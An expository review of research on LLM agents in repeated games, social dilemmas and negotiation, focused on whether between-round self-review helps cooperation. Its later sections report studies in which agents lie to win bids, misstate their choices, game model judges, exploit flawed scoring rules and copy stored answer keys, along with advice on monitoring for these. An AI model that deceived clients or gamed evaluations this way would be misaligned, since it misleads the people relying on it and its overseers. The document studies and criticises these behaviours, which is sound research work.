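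A prompt this general leaves the model to work out what its opponent is doing and which of its own moves were mistakes. Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, built an agent on GPT-4o that handles both tasks explicitly. They call it Reflective Hypothetical Mind. After each round it does the following:

1. The model proposes hypotheses about the opponent's strategy, such as "the opponent counters my previous move", and predicts the next move under each of the three best.
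2. The harness scores each hypothesis by whether its prediction came true.
3. The harness calculates regret, which is how much more the agent would have earned with its best possible move, given what the opponent did.
4. The agent keeps its current policy if results are steady or improving. Otherwise it switches to another policy or asks the model for a new one.

The agent updates the score V of a hypothesis by the rule V ← V + 0.3(r − V), where r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. It relies on a hypothesis once V reaches 0.7. Starting from zero, the score rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, so a new hypothesis needs four correct predictions in a row. One wrong prediction lowers even a score of 1 to 0.4. The drop lets the agent react quickly when an opponent changes its behaviour, but the prisoner's dilemma in these experiments lasted only ten rounds, so a new hypothesis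 could take almost half the game to reach 0.7. Until one reaches it, the agent uses its most recent guess.

### What regret says about cooperation

Liu, Zhang and Wen gave the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 6 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and 10 and 0 when one player betrays the other. The regret for each choice is then:

| Opponent's move | Regret for cooperating | Regret for defecting |
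|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Defect | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

Cooperating always produces regret and defecting never does, so a review based only on regret would recommend defecting after every round, whoever the opponent was.

That would be poor advice against tit-for-tat. The experiments used a version that also always defects in round ten. An agent that always cooperated with it would earn 54 points over the ten rounds, compared with 28 for one that always defected. The regret formula doesn't account for this because it holds the opponent's move fixed, while tit-for-tat's next move depends on the agent's last one.

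The agent combines regret with expected payoff when it scores a policy, but this doesn't solve the problem. Let u be the payoff from a choice against the opponent's predicted move, and u* the best payoff available against that move. With a weight λ on regret, the score is:

(1 − λ)u − λ(u* − u) = u − λu*

The term λu* is the same for both choices, so it can't affect which one scores higher. If the agent expects the other player to cooperate, cooperating scores 6 − 10λ and defecting scores 10 − 10λ, so defecting stays 4 points ahead whatever λ is. If the regret comes from earlier rounds instead, it counts more directly against cooperating.

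Liu, Zhang and Wen report that their full agent restored cooperation with a tit-for-tat opponent by choosing to cooperate, while a version that modelled the opponent but didn't reflect fell into a cycle of mutual defection. The formula for a single round can't explain this difference. The language model may have noticed the cycle when it reviewed the history in words, or it may have estimated payoffs over several rounds. The full agent had both reflection and a policy-update step that the other version lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

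The paper includes a proof that the method converges to a best response, but the proof assumes that the opponent's strategy doesn't change over time. An opponent that also reviews its own play between rounds would break this assumption. The best response in the proof is the move that maximises the payoff against a predicted move. In a prisoner's dilemma that move is to defect, so the proof gives no reason to expect the cooperation seen in the experiment.

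### Whether the extra machinery paid off

Liu, Zhang and Wen compared their agent with a plain GPT-4o agent, which read the history and chose a move, and with one that used Shinn and colleagues' Reflexion to write an assessment of its play after each round. They ran each game five times. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best performer depended on the opponent:

| Opponent | Highest average reward |
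|---|---|
| Always defects | Reflective Hypothetical Mind |
| Tit-for-tat | Reflective Hypothetical Mind |
| Surrenders after retaliation | Reflective Hypothetical Mind |
| Cooperates until betrayed, then always defects | Plain model |
| Language model told to be cooperative | Plain model |
| Language model told to act like a person | Plain model |

Reflexion, the method closest to ordinary self-review, didn't come first against any of the six opponents. The plain model did best against both language-model opponents, the ones most like the partners a deployed agent would meet. With only five runs of each game, small differences in reward mean little, but the results give a developer no reason to add a reflection step for this game alone.

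The rewards also count only the agent's own points. The surrendering opponent starts by defecting, then cooperates permanently once the agent defects in return. An agent that defected in all ten rounds could earn 92 points and leave its opponent with 2. If it defected once and then cooperated, both would earn 56, and their combined score would be 18 points higher. A high score against this opponent therefore partly reflects how much the agent exploited it.

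The evidence for the full agent is stronger in other games. In rock-paper-scissors, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the full agent earned the most overall, while Reflexion and the plain model earned moderate rewards. Against opponents that always made the same move, modelling the opponent without reflection worked about as well as the full method. Reflection and policy updates seem to have helped mainly when the opponent's moves followed a changing pattern. In a game where players divide a budget among three battlefields, Reflexion and the plain model got much worse as the number of possible divisions grew, while the full agent kept its lead.

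### Longer histories

A review between rounds needs a record of past play. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that record an agent should see. They had copies of seven open-weight models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, and varied the number of past rounds in the prompt from 0 to 80. The prompt asked agents to maximise their long-term total and to think through the rules and the history before each move, which is close to a review of past play.

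With no history, most models cooperated little in most of the games. A short record usually helped a great deal. Beyond that, a longer record reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game:

| Model and game | Cooperation with 2 rounds visible | Cooperation with 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods game | 75.4% | 4.0% |
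| Llama 4 Scout, public goods game | 82.6% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, trust game | 51.2% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods game | 99.8% | 100.0% |

This reduced some models' own rewards. In the trust game, in which a player can invest with a partner who may not share the returns, Gemma's reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19. The prisoner's dilemma was much less affected than the other games, and five of the seven models cooperated in almost every round of it, whether they saw one past round or 80.

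The problem came from the content of the record, not its length. In the trust game, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models they tested. This helps diagnose the problem, but falsifying the record is not a remedy, because the agent would also trust a partner who had been betraying it all along.

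An agent's long memory also affected partners with short memories. When an agent that saw 80 rounds played the trust game with a copy that saw only two, the agent with the longer record cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout. A developer who gives only one agent a full history to review may therefore lower the payoffs of its unchanged partners.

Written reasoning often made the decline in cooperation worse. With 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time in one of the games when it gave only a decision, but 6.9% of the time when it first wrote out its reasoning. In the same kind of comparison, Gemma 3 12B's cooperation rate fell by 64.7 percentage points. Both figures come from the game with the most extreme result for that model. *The Memory Curse* suggests that a model writing about a long history spends more of its text listing past betrayals, which makes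 retaliation easier to justify.

The style of reasoning may matter as much as the amount. In settings where cooperation survived, the models wrote more about long-term consequences in their reasoning and less about past behaviour and risk. To test whether forward-looking reasoning causes cooperation, the researchers trained the small model Mistral 7B on examples of it from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, the model's cooperation in that game rose from 50.3% to 99.9%. In the trust game, which was not used in training, it rose from 34.8% to 100%.

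The researchers chose the training examples for their reasoning, not their final decision, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation. Mistral may therefore have learned to cooperate without learning to consider long-term consequences. The effect carried over to games with different names for the options, so the model is unlikely to have only memorised a label, but a general habit of cooperating would carry over too. Testing the model against partners who persistently defect would help to distinguish such a habit from considering long-term consequences, because a model that considers them should stop cooperating with those partners.

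The number of rounds visible in a between-round review should therefore be chosen by testing rather than set as high as possible. A window of two to five rounds is a reasonable starting point in games like these, but if an opponent betrays the agent only occasionally, the evidence may fall outside it.

### Reflection among agents that gossip

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that never meet the same partner twice. Their system, ALIGN, gives these agents a public channel for gossip. In the donation game, one player can give up 1 point so that another receives 5. The recipient then posts a message about the donor, in a tone that can range from praise to harsh criticism.

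The prompt tells each agent to maximise its own long-term payoff. Donating can serve that goal if later donors reward a good reputation. In theory, gossip can sustain cooperation when the weight an agent gives to the next round's payoff, relative to the current round's, is at least the ratio of a donation's cost to its benefit. That ratio is one fifth here, and the main experiments set the weight at 0.99.

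ALIGN agents also have a reflection step, in which the model reviews everything it knows, considers how to achieve its objective and stores the result in memory. Zhu and colleagues removed the step and left the gossip in place, so this is one of the few direct tests of reflection in a repeated social dilemma:

| Model | Cooperation with reflection | Cooperation without reflection |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 100% | 100% |
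| o4-mini | 98% | 97% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 94% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% |

For five of the eight models, reflection changed cooperation by six points or less. Kimi and Qwen cooperated only when they could reflect. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reflection helps weaker models avoid persistent defection but that gossip is the main cause of cooperation. The comparison with agents that couldn't gossip supports the second conclusion. Without gossip, DeepSeek with thinking on never cooperated.

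The first part is harder to accept because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, cooperated much less with reflection than without it. Its average reward was also lower, at 1.21 points a round against 1.96, since everyone earns more in this game when all players cooperate. Each figure comes from five runs, and Gemini's results with reflection varied widely between them, so the true effect could be much smaller. But the same uncertainty applies to Kimi and Qwen with reflection, and a developer couldn't have predicted from a model's general ability whether reflection would make it cooperate more or less.

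Zhu and colleagues also varied how much agents were to value the future. With a discount factor of 0.1, below the one-fifth threshold, DeepSeek with thinking on stopped cooperating completely. Its stored reflection for one such decision compared the immediate gain of 1 point with the heavily discounted loss of reputation. GPT-4o mini still cooperated in every round. Reflecting on an objective can change behaviour only if the model connects the objective to its choice, and the two models differed greatly in this respect.

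### Reflection in competitive games and negotiation

Researchers who build agents for longer games often include a reflection step and report only how the whole agent performs. A few have also tested the agent with only that step removed. *UNO Arena for Evaluating Sequential Decision-Making Capability of Large Language Models* (2024) reports such a test for an agent that plays the card game UNO. The agent's win rate against a plain language model fell by 4% without reflection on the history of the game and by 3% without reflection on strategy.

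In Avalon, players secretly belong to a good or an evil side and try to work out who is on which. *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation* (2023) describes agents that revise their strategies between games. When the evil players kept a fixed strategy but could still learn from how others played, their win rate fell by 20% and they played less aggressively. The test lasted ten games, so the drop is about two extra losses and could easily be luck. A step that helps an agent beat its opponents also may not help the group.

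Negotiation is different because all the parties may prefer a deal to none. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) simulated talks on new regulations in which five agents had 15 turns to reach agreement, after which an authority would decide any open issues. On each turn, one agent was shown only the last five turns and could support, oppose, concede, make a counter-offer or leave.

Of 315 negotiations in which agents kept no notes, 314 ended without agreement. Turning on the models' own reasoning modes did not change this, although in one scenario DeepSeek V3.2 tried a greater variety of moves and softened its position in 93% of runs. Judging the agents only by how thoughtfully they seemed to negotiate would have missed how rarely they reached a deal.

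Andric then had each agent update a private notebook before every move, recording its own and the others' concessions, the current state of the talks, an assessment of the opponents and the issues still open. With the notebook, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2 reached agreement in 84 of 90 negotiations, and GPT-4.1 in 32 of 45. The agents had to write the structured notes themselves to get this effect. Private free-form reflection, longer output and a ready-made copy of the notes didn't produce it.

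The headings may partly explain why the agents agreed more often, because an agent that has to list its concessions might take this as a hint to make some. The failure of the ready-made notes suggests that the headings alone weren't enough. Andric doesn't present the notebook as a fix, since agents that almost always agree simulate human negotiators as poorly as agents that never do.

It is also unclear whether the agents' clients would have been better off with an agreement. The scenarios assigned no payoffs to the possible deals, and leaving an issue to the authority carried no penalty. An agent that reached agreement may have conceded points that the authority would have decided in its favour.

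## Self-review when misleading others pays

A negotiator can also win better terms by saying something false. Suppose a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000, and a junior developer can build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days. If the developer states its true timetable and loses the contract, it will immediately see why when it reviews its bid. It can't work any faster, so it can change only what it tells the client. Reviewing the failed bid therefore gives it a reason to promise the site in 14 days, even though nobody asked it to lie.

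Selection can have the same effect on a model that never reasons its way to a lie. If a designer tries several versions of an agent and keeps whichever wins most often, versions that happen to mislead the client will survive whenever misleading works. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this kind of selection on two small models. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and El and Zou trained them on the ones a simulated audience preferred. Harmful content, such as false claims about a product, became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most rates of false claims stayed low. Misrepresentation in Qwen3-8B's sales pitches, for example, rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Disinformation in Llama 3.1 8B's posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

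Whether a lie pays depends on the client as well as the bidder. Let V be the value of the contract, and let p₁ and p₀ be the chances of winning it with a false bid and a truthful one. If the client discovers the lie with probability q, at a cost C to the bidder, lying pays when:

(p₁ − p₀)V > qC

In a one-off sale to a client who can't check anything, the right-hand side is zero, so any increase in the chance of winning is enough.

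### The bidding experiment

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) wrote the website scenario and 49 others for *Evolving Deception*, which tests what reflection does under these conditions. Each scenario has two bidders, whose private profiles list their true skills, costs and timetables. GPT-4o plays the client, which reads only what the bidders say and names a winner. It also plays an auditor, which compares each statement with the bidder's profile and counts the falsehoods.

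One bidder then reflects on the result and the client's feedback, much as in Reflexion, but rewrites its own instructions before bidding again.

The neutral reflection prompt asks the agent to analyse why it won or lost and what it could have done better "to maximize your utility". In the setting closest to ordinary use, the bidder's original instructions neither allow nor forbid deception. They tell it to highlight its strengths and persuade the client that it is the best choice. The table shows the results in this setting before and after one cycle:

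| Model | Win rate | Share of sessions with a falsehood | Share of turns with a falsehood | Falsehoods per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.06 → 0.48 | 0.94 → 0.98 | 0.64 → 0.78 | 3.46 → 3.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 → 0.36 | 0.90 → 0.96 | 0.54 → 0.70 | 3.06 → 3.54 |
| Grok-4 | 0.10 → 0.40 | 0.86 → 0.90 | 0.36 → 0.48 | 3.26 → 3.64 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.08 → 0.44 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 3.62 → 3.74 |
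| Kimi-K2 | 0.02 → 0.32 | 0.88 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 3.54 → 3.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.40 → 0.60 | 3.02 → 3.42 |

Every figure rose for every model. Ying and colleagues conclude that agents that reflect while competing gradually become more deceptive, and that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy.

The researchers also ran the cycle with instructions that allowed bidders to misrepresent themselves. Win rates after reflection were similar, from 0.24 for DeepSeek to 0.56 for Qwen. Reflection narrowed the gap in behaviour between agents with and without permission to deceive for five of the six models. According to the paper, it closes the gap, but permission still added 8 to 16 percentage points to the share of deceptive turns.

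### Doubts about the gains

Before the models reflected, 84% to 94% of their sessions already contained at least one falsehood, so reflection can't have introduced the deception. After reflection, the number of falsehoods per session rose by only 3% to 16%, while win rates rose at least fourfold.

GPT-5's extra wins after reflection are hard to attribute to more frequent lying. Before reflection, permission to deceive raised its share of deceptive turns from 0.64 to 0.78, but it still won only 8% of sessions. After reflection, it reached the same share without permission to deceive and won 48%. Its lies may have become more persuasive, or its bids may have improved in ways unrelated to lying. Ying and colleagues didn't include a comparison group that bid again without reflecting, so the effect of reflection itself is also uncertain.

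The starting figures also have problems. They match the results of a separate test in which each bidder made a single proposal. The client's prompt required it to name one of the two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100%. But averaged over the six models, one bidder won about 6% of sessions and the other about 2%, leaving more than 90% without a recorded winner. When the bidders debated over several turns, their win rates added up to 100%. If the client also named a winner every time after reflection, GPT-5, at 48%, won slightly less often than its opponent, which hadn't reflected.

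The deception figures from the same test are also inconsistent. A bidder that makes one proposal has only one turn, so the share of sessions with a falsehood should equal the share of turns with a falsehood, but for GPT-5 they are 0.94 and 0.64. The direction of the change may still be right, since it is the same in all six models, but the size of the jump in win rates is not a reliable estimate of the effect of one reflection.

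Ying and colleagues used GPT-4o as both client and auditor, a potential weakness that they checked fairly well. Two human experts reviewed 50 sessions and agreed with the client's choice in 96% of them. Their judgements of which turns were deceptive also matched the auditor's closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, the experts chose winners from the same conversations, so they couldn't verify a bidder's promises either. The high agreement shows that people would have fallen for the same bids, but not that deception would win against a client who asked for references or withheld payment until delivery.

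The claim about evolutionary stability goes well beyond the experiment. If E(X, Y) is the payoff of strategy X against strategy Y, deception, D, is evolutionarily stable when, for any alternative H, either E(D, D) > E(H, D), or the two are equal and E(D, H) > E(H, H). This means a few newcomers with another strategy can't do better than the deceivers around them. Two equally deceptive bidders would each win half their contracts, so for deception to be stable, an honest newcomer would have to win less than half of its contracts against them. Ying and colleagues let one bidder rewrite its instructions once, but testing the claim would take a population of bidders and many rounds of copying, as in the simulations by Willis and colleagues.

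### Lying before any reflection

Models misstate their intentions in much simpler games too. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had eight models play matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The model chose first, in secret, and then sent the other player a message. The prompts didn't mention deception. Claude 3 Opus misreported its choice in 32 of 144 trials, and Llama 3 70B did so in 71.

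Five of the eight models lied significantly less when the other player had already chosen, so that lying couldn't help them. The counts fell to 5 for Claude and 25 for Llama. These are older models, but the result matters for self-review because a model that already responds to the rewards for lying doesn't need a reflection step to discover them. A review that draws attention to those rewards may be enough to make it lie more.

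Newer models also mislead, though not very profitably. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), models bargained over groceries, and in some trials only one side knew the other's price limit. For all five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the better-informed side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 on an honesty scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. Yet the better-informed side got the worse deal. When only the seller knew both limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as seller took 29% of the available gain and the buyer took 70%.

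Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, using its own profit as the main reward. In the strongest case, training it as the seller moved the price in its favour by 47% of the available gain, and the average price was above the most that the buyer should have paid. The trained seller's honesty score fell by as much as 0.72 points. When the same trained model played both sides, it closed fewer deals and the two sides' combined gain fell. These results support the idea that judging an agent by its winnings alone can make it less honest, but the experiment didn't test reflection because it changed the model's weights rather than its written instructions.

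### Guiding the reflection

Ying and colleagues also tried guiding the agents' reflection. In one version, they told agents to use deceptive tactics and to "win the deal at all costs". In another, they told agents to win by being the best option and added, "Do not lie, as being caught will ruin your reputation." These tests covered only ten scenarios and three models, and the agents' original instructions always allowed deception. The agents told not to lie therefore had conflicting instructions. They were also warned about their reputation, although they had none in the experiment.

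Honesty guidance did not stop the models from winning. Gemini won every session after honesty guidance, so deception guidance could not have raised its win rate. Kimi won 90% of its sessions after deception guidance.

The honesty-guided agents still told falsehoods in about 40% of their turns, roughly half Gemini's share after neutral reflection. But Gemini and Kimi told more falsehoods per session, 5.3 to 5.4 compared with about 3.7 after neutral reflection. Ying and colleagues interpret this increase as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires. However, they define the measure as a count of false claims, so these agents told more lies in fewer turns. Because hardly any of the bidders were truthful, the results are little evidence of how a truthful bidder would do.

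The evidence that deception transfers better to new situations is also thin. Ying and colleagues tested strategies that agents had developed in one scenario on the other nine. Agents that hadn't reflected won 11% to 22% of the new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won all of them after deception guidance, and Qwen won 67% after honesty guidance. Ying and colleagues call honesty fragile because of Qwen's gap between the two kinds of guidance, which is three scenarios out of nine. Qwen's honesty-guided strategy still won at least three times as often as agents that hadn't reflected.

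How well a standard works in a review prompt may depend on the model. Even in Taylor and Bergen's simple game, a reminder that lying is morally wrong eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's lies but only reduced Llama 3 70B's lies from 71 to 58.

### Whether agents recognise their own falsehoods

Language models often make false statements by mistake, but the agents' written reflections suggest that many of the false bids were deliberate, at least in the sense that the agents planned them first. After neutral reflection, Gemini explicitly chose deception in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. Under honesty guidance, Qwen decided to stop deceiving in 90% of turns. Kimi did so in 60%, and in another 30% it still chose to deceive.

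Ying and colleagues then asked agents to judge whether their own statements had been deceptive, and compared the answers with the auditor's. They measured recall, the share of deceptive statements that the agent labelled deceptive. After neutral or honesty-guided reflection, recall was 1.00 for all three models. After deception-guided reflection, it fell to 0.67 for Gemini and 0.70 for Qwen. Precision stayed at 1.00, so no agent labelled an honest statement deceptive.

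The paper describes the missed cases as self-deception. A simpler explanation is that the agents applied a different definition. Their guidance authorised deceptive tactics, and an agent might not count an authorised tactic as deception. Kimi, for example, admitted to giving misleading information but called it "bluffing", a standard practice in bargaining. Another possibility is that an agent ordered to win at all costs may have lied in its self-assessment. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it had only ten scenarios and no way to observe what the models represent internally.

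The cause may matter less to a designer than knowing when self-review is unreliable. In this small test, asking an agent whether it had misled anyone worked well except when its instructions favoured deception, which is when an honest answer would be most useful.

### When the score itself is misled

A client who believes a false promise is like an evaluator who gives poor work a high score. The second case is an example of what researchers call reward hacking, where a system raises its score without getting better at the task the score is supposed to measure.

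*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that reflection can lead a model to exploit a loophole it would otherwise almost never find. The researchers gave OpenAI models tasks with flawed scoring rules, showed them their low scores and asked them to reflect and try again. After repeated reflection, the models began to exploit the flaws, for instance by misreporting which parts of a job they had finished. On one task, GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of runs with reflection. Other models reached rates of up to 97%. Because only gaming the rules could earn a high score in these tasks, the experiment doesn't show how often a model would choose the loophole if honest work could also earn one.

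Reward hacking can also happen without deliberate misreporting. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used the criticise-then-rewrite procedure on 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, one copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. Human readers scored the same drafts with the same marking guide. The model's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores stalled and then fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

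To find the cause, Pan and colleagues had another copy of GPT-3.5 score each draft without the earlier ones. Its scores stayed close to the human scores, so the model could judge the essays reasonably well, and the conversation seems to have distorted its judgement. The gap between the model's scores and the human scores appeared when writer and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, and it grew when both were given three rounds instead of one. When they were given different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant, though a small gap could easily go undetected in a sample of 23 essays. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores also improved in later rounds.

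Better models haven't removed the problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems in which one model rewrote the instructions of a second model, the agent, to raise the agent's score from a model judge. In a contract review task, the rewriting model found that the judge favoured certain terms and added an instruction to open every explanation with a passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent got no better at finding defects. The report has no controlled comparisons, but the instructions themselves make the mechanism clear.

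A model's score can also rise while the quality of its answers falls when training updates its weights. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on another model's verdicts at first became better at reasoning. Later its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator approved. Including known correct answers for as little as 1% of the training questions prevented the collapse.

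### Lessons that outlast the task

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes refining an answer within a conversation from revising instructions that an agent will use again. Agents that carry written lessons between attempts, as in Reflexion, do the latter. A misleading lesson can therefore affect every later client, while a misleading answer affects only the client who receives it.

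The lessons may recommend nothing improper when the agent writes them. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes how an agent identifies habits that coincided with success or satisfied users in the past, then reuses them as shortcuts when they no longer serve the real goal. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes a more direct route to improper behavior. If an agent's memory repeatedly records that following a rule brought a modest reward and breaking it brought a large one, the agent can come to treat that record as evidence against the rule and gradually stop following it.

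The change can be abrupt. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested models with a memory of past successes and failures, and some took unsafe actions that none took without the memory. In a customer service scenario, specific incidents in the agent's experience could set off a sudden shift towards gaming the reward. A designer who tests an agent once a month could therefore miss the point at which its behaviour changed.

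### Warning signs a designer can monitor

The clearest sign is a rising score without a matching rise in an independent measure of quality. For a bidding agent, the score is its win rate, and the independent measure could be the share of promises it keeps. For written work, the independent measure could come from a judge that starts each time from a fresh context. This is cheap, and such a judge closely matched human readers in Pan and colleagues' test. It still has the model's usual blind spots, so people should score a sample too.

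Another check uses cases that the agent never sees during review. Wahi raises an alarm when the pass rate improves on the cases used for rewriting but not on those held back. With only four to eight cases held back, a single case changes their pass rate by 12 to 25 percentage points, and Wahi found that such small sets revealed only gross failures.

A suspiciously good result can be a sign of cheating. In one of Wahi's systems, agents scored 100% on 47 contract cases by finding stored copies of the answers. Without access to those files, they scored 68%. The cheating came to light because the agents had matched a faulty answer key in one case, which no honest analysis could have done. Wahi now plants impossible cases. A designer could test a bidding agent the same way, by giving it a client whose requirements it can't meet and reading the transcript if it wins the bid.

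The rewritten instructions are worth reading after every cycle. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) had frontier models revise a smaller model's instructions by reviewing its attempts and rewards. One task rewarded the smaller model for agreeing with delusional beliefs, but only when the user seemed to trust AI. When the revised instructions led to frequent reward hacking, they often described the strategy plainly. Deleting those passages reduced the hacking and improved performance on the real goal. In most of these runs, Biddulph and Carroll had asked the revising models to look for such strategies, because the models otherwise seemed to avoid suggesting them.

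Revised instructions that don't tell an agent to lie are weaker evidence of honesty than they seem. Biddulph and Carroll found that such instructions may leave out a bad habit the model already has, since it doesn't need to be told to do what it already does. This applies to the bidding agents, which lied in most sessions before they reflected. A designer should therefore also have a program or a separate model compare the agent's claims with the facts it was given, before the first review and after each one. A high rate of false claims at the start matters, and so does a later increase, even if the instructions never mention them.

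The other party's results can reveal problems that the agent's messages don't show. After Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained their bargaining model, its messages in one example stayed as bland as before, but its price offers went past the limit at which the other side should have walked away. A monitor that read only the messages would have found little to report, but recording what each partner gained or lost would have caught the problem.

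## Telling the model what to check for

A model asked only to reflect on its choice isn't told what makes a choice good, so it has to pick a standard itself. GPT-4o had to do this when Li and Shirado told it to "consider the outcomes". Even when a prompt names a standard, the model may not apply it. Ying and colleagues' bidding agents kept telling falsehoods after they were told not to lie.

A developer could ask the model to check its own payoff, the other player's likely move, what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or whether its choice is safe and fair. Checking its own payoff is the simplest, but in a one-round social dilemma, defecting always gives the higher payoff. Researchers have tested the other checks mostly by adding an instruction before the model's first answer, so only some of the results are about self-review.

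### Predicting the other player's move

In the game Battle of the Sexes, two players earn points only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. If both choose football, player 1 gets 10 points and player 2 gets 7. If both choose ballet, the payoffs are reversed. People who play it repeatedly often alternate between the two options.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a program that alternated between the options. GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds. But when the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when it was an outside observer of the same game.

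Akata and colleagues then made GPT-4 predict the other player's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. GPT-4 began to alternate, and the players matched in eight rounds out of ten. Under the game's payoffs, GPT-4's total would rise from 50 points to 71 and the program's from 35 to 65. But the results appear to depend on which side GPT-4 played. As player 2, it matched the program in five rounds without the prediction and three with it. Each figure seems to come from a single ten-round game, so neither change is reliable.

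The experiment with people is stronger evidence. Akata and colleagues had 195 participants play ten rounds of Battle of the Sexes and ten of the prisoner's dilemma. One group played against plain GPT-4, and the other played against a version that predicted their move before choosing its own. The participants didn't know whether their opponent was a person.

| Effect of GPT-4 predicting first | Regression estimate | 95% confidence interval |
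|---|---|---|
| Matching in Battle of the Sexes | 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.51 |
| Participants' score in Battle of the Sexes | 0.74 | 0.32 to 1.15 |
| Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 0.24 | 0.05 to 0.42 |
| Participants' score in the prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | −0.31 to 0.51 |

If the matching estimate is in log-odds, as the type of test suggests, it corresponds to raising a matching rate of 50% to about 58%. This gain is modest, and at least part of it went to the people playing against GPT-4.

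A correct prediction doesn't always make a model more cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its opponent would defect once and cooperate in every other round. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which by the game's payoffs would earn it 95 points and its opponent 5. When they told it instead that other players sometimes make mistakes, it started cooperating again after a defection. Knowing the other player's move helps both players in Battle of the Sexes, because both want to match, but in the prisoner's dilemma it lets a selfish player safely betray a cooperator. A developer who asks for a prediction therefore also has to say what the model should do with it.

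GPT-4 made its prediction before its first answer. A review step could ask for the same prediction, but Akata and colleagues didn't test that, and there is no obvious reason to delay the prediction until after the model has chosen.

### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

In moral philosophy, universalization means judging an action by asking, "What if everybody does that?" *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea in GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource. In one scenario, they fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit, so together they can take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 each, without depleting it. If the stock drops below 5 tons, the fishing ends. Most models emptied the lake almost at once. Across this and two equivalent scenarios, the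 best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53% of runs.

The researchers then added a statement to each agent's memory: "if everyone takes more than f(t), the shared resources will decrease next month." The agents saw the current sustainable limit in place of f(t). Excluding two cases that had already reached 12 months, average survival rose by four months and the average catch by 29 units.

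Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing scenario with a handful of runs per model:

| Model | Months survived, without → with the statement | Catch per agent in tons (maximum 120) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1 → 12 | 20 → 120 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 → 12 | 29 → 89 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 → 12 | 23 → 74 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 → 6.7 | 27 → 51 |
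| GPT-4o | 12 → 12 | 71 → 116 |

For two Llama 2 models, the resource still collapsed in the first month. The GPT-4o result is the most revealing, because that model had been catching far less than it safely could and caught nearly the maximum with the statement. A number for the safe limit would explain this increase better than a moral reminder to think of others, which would hardly make a player take more fish. Piatti and colleagues also found that models that were better at calculating the limit kept the resource going for longer. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the number, though neither team tested the question without the number. This gives developers a reason to include any such figure in the first prompt.

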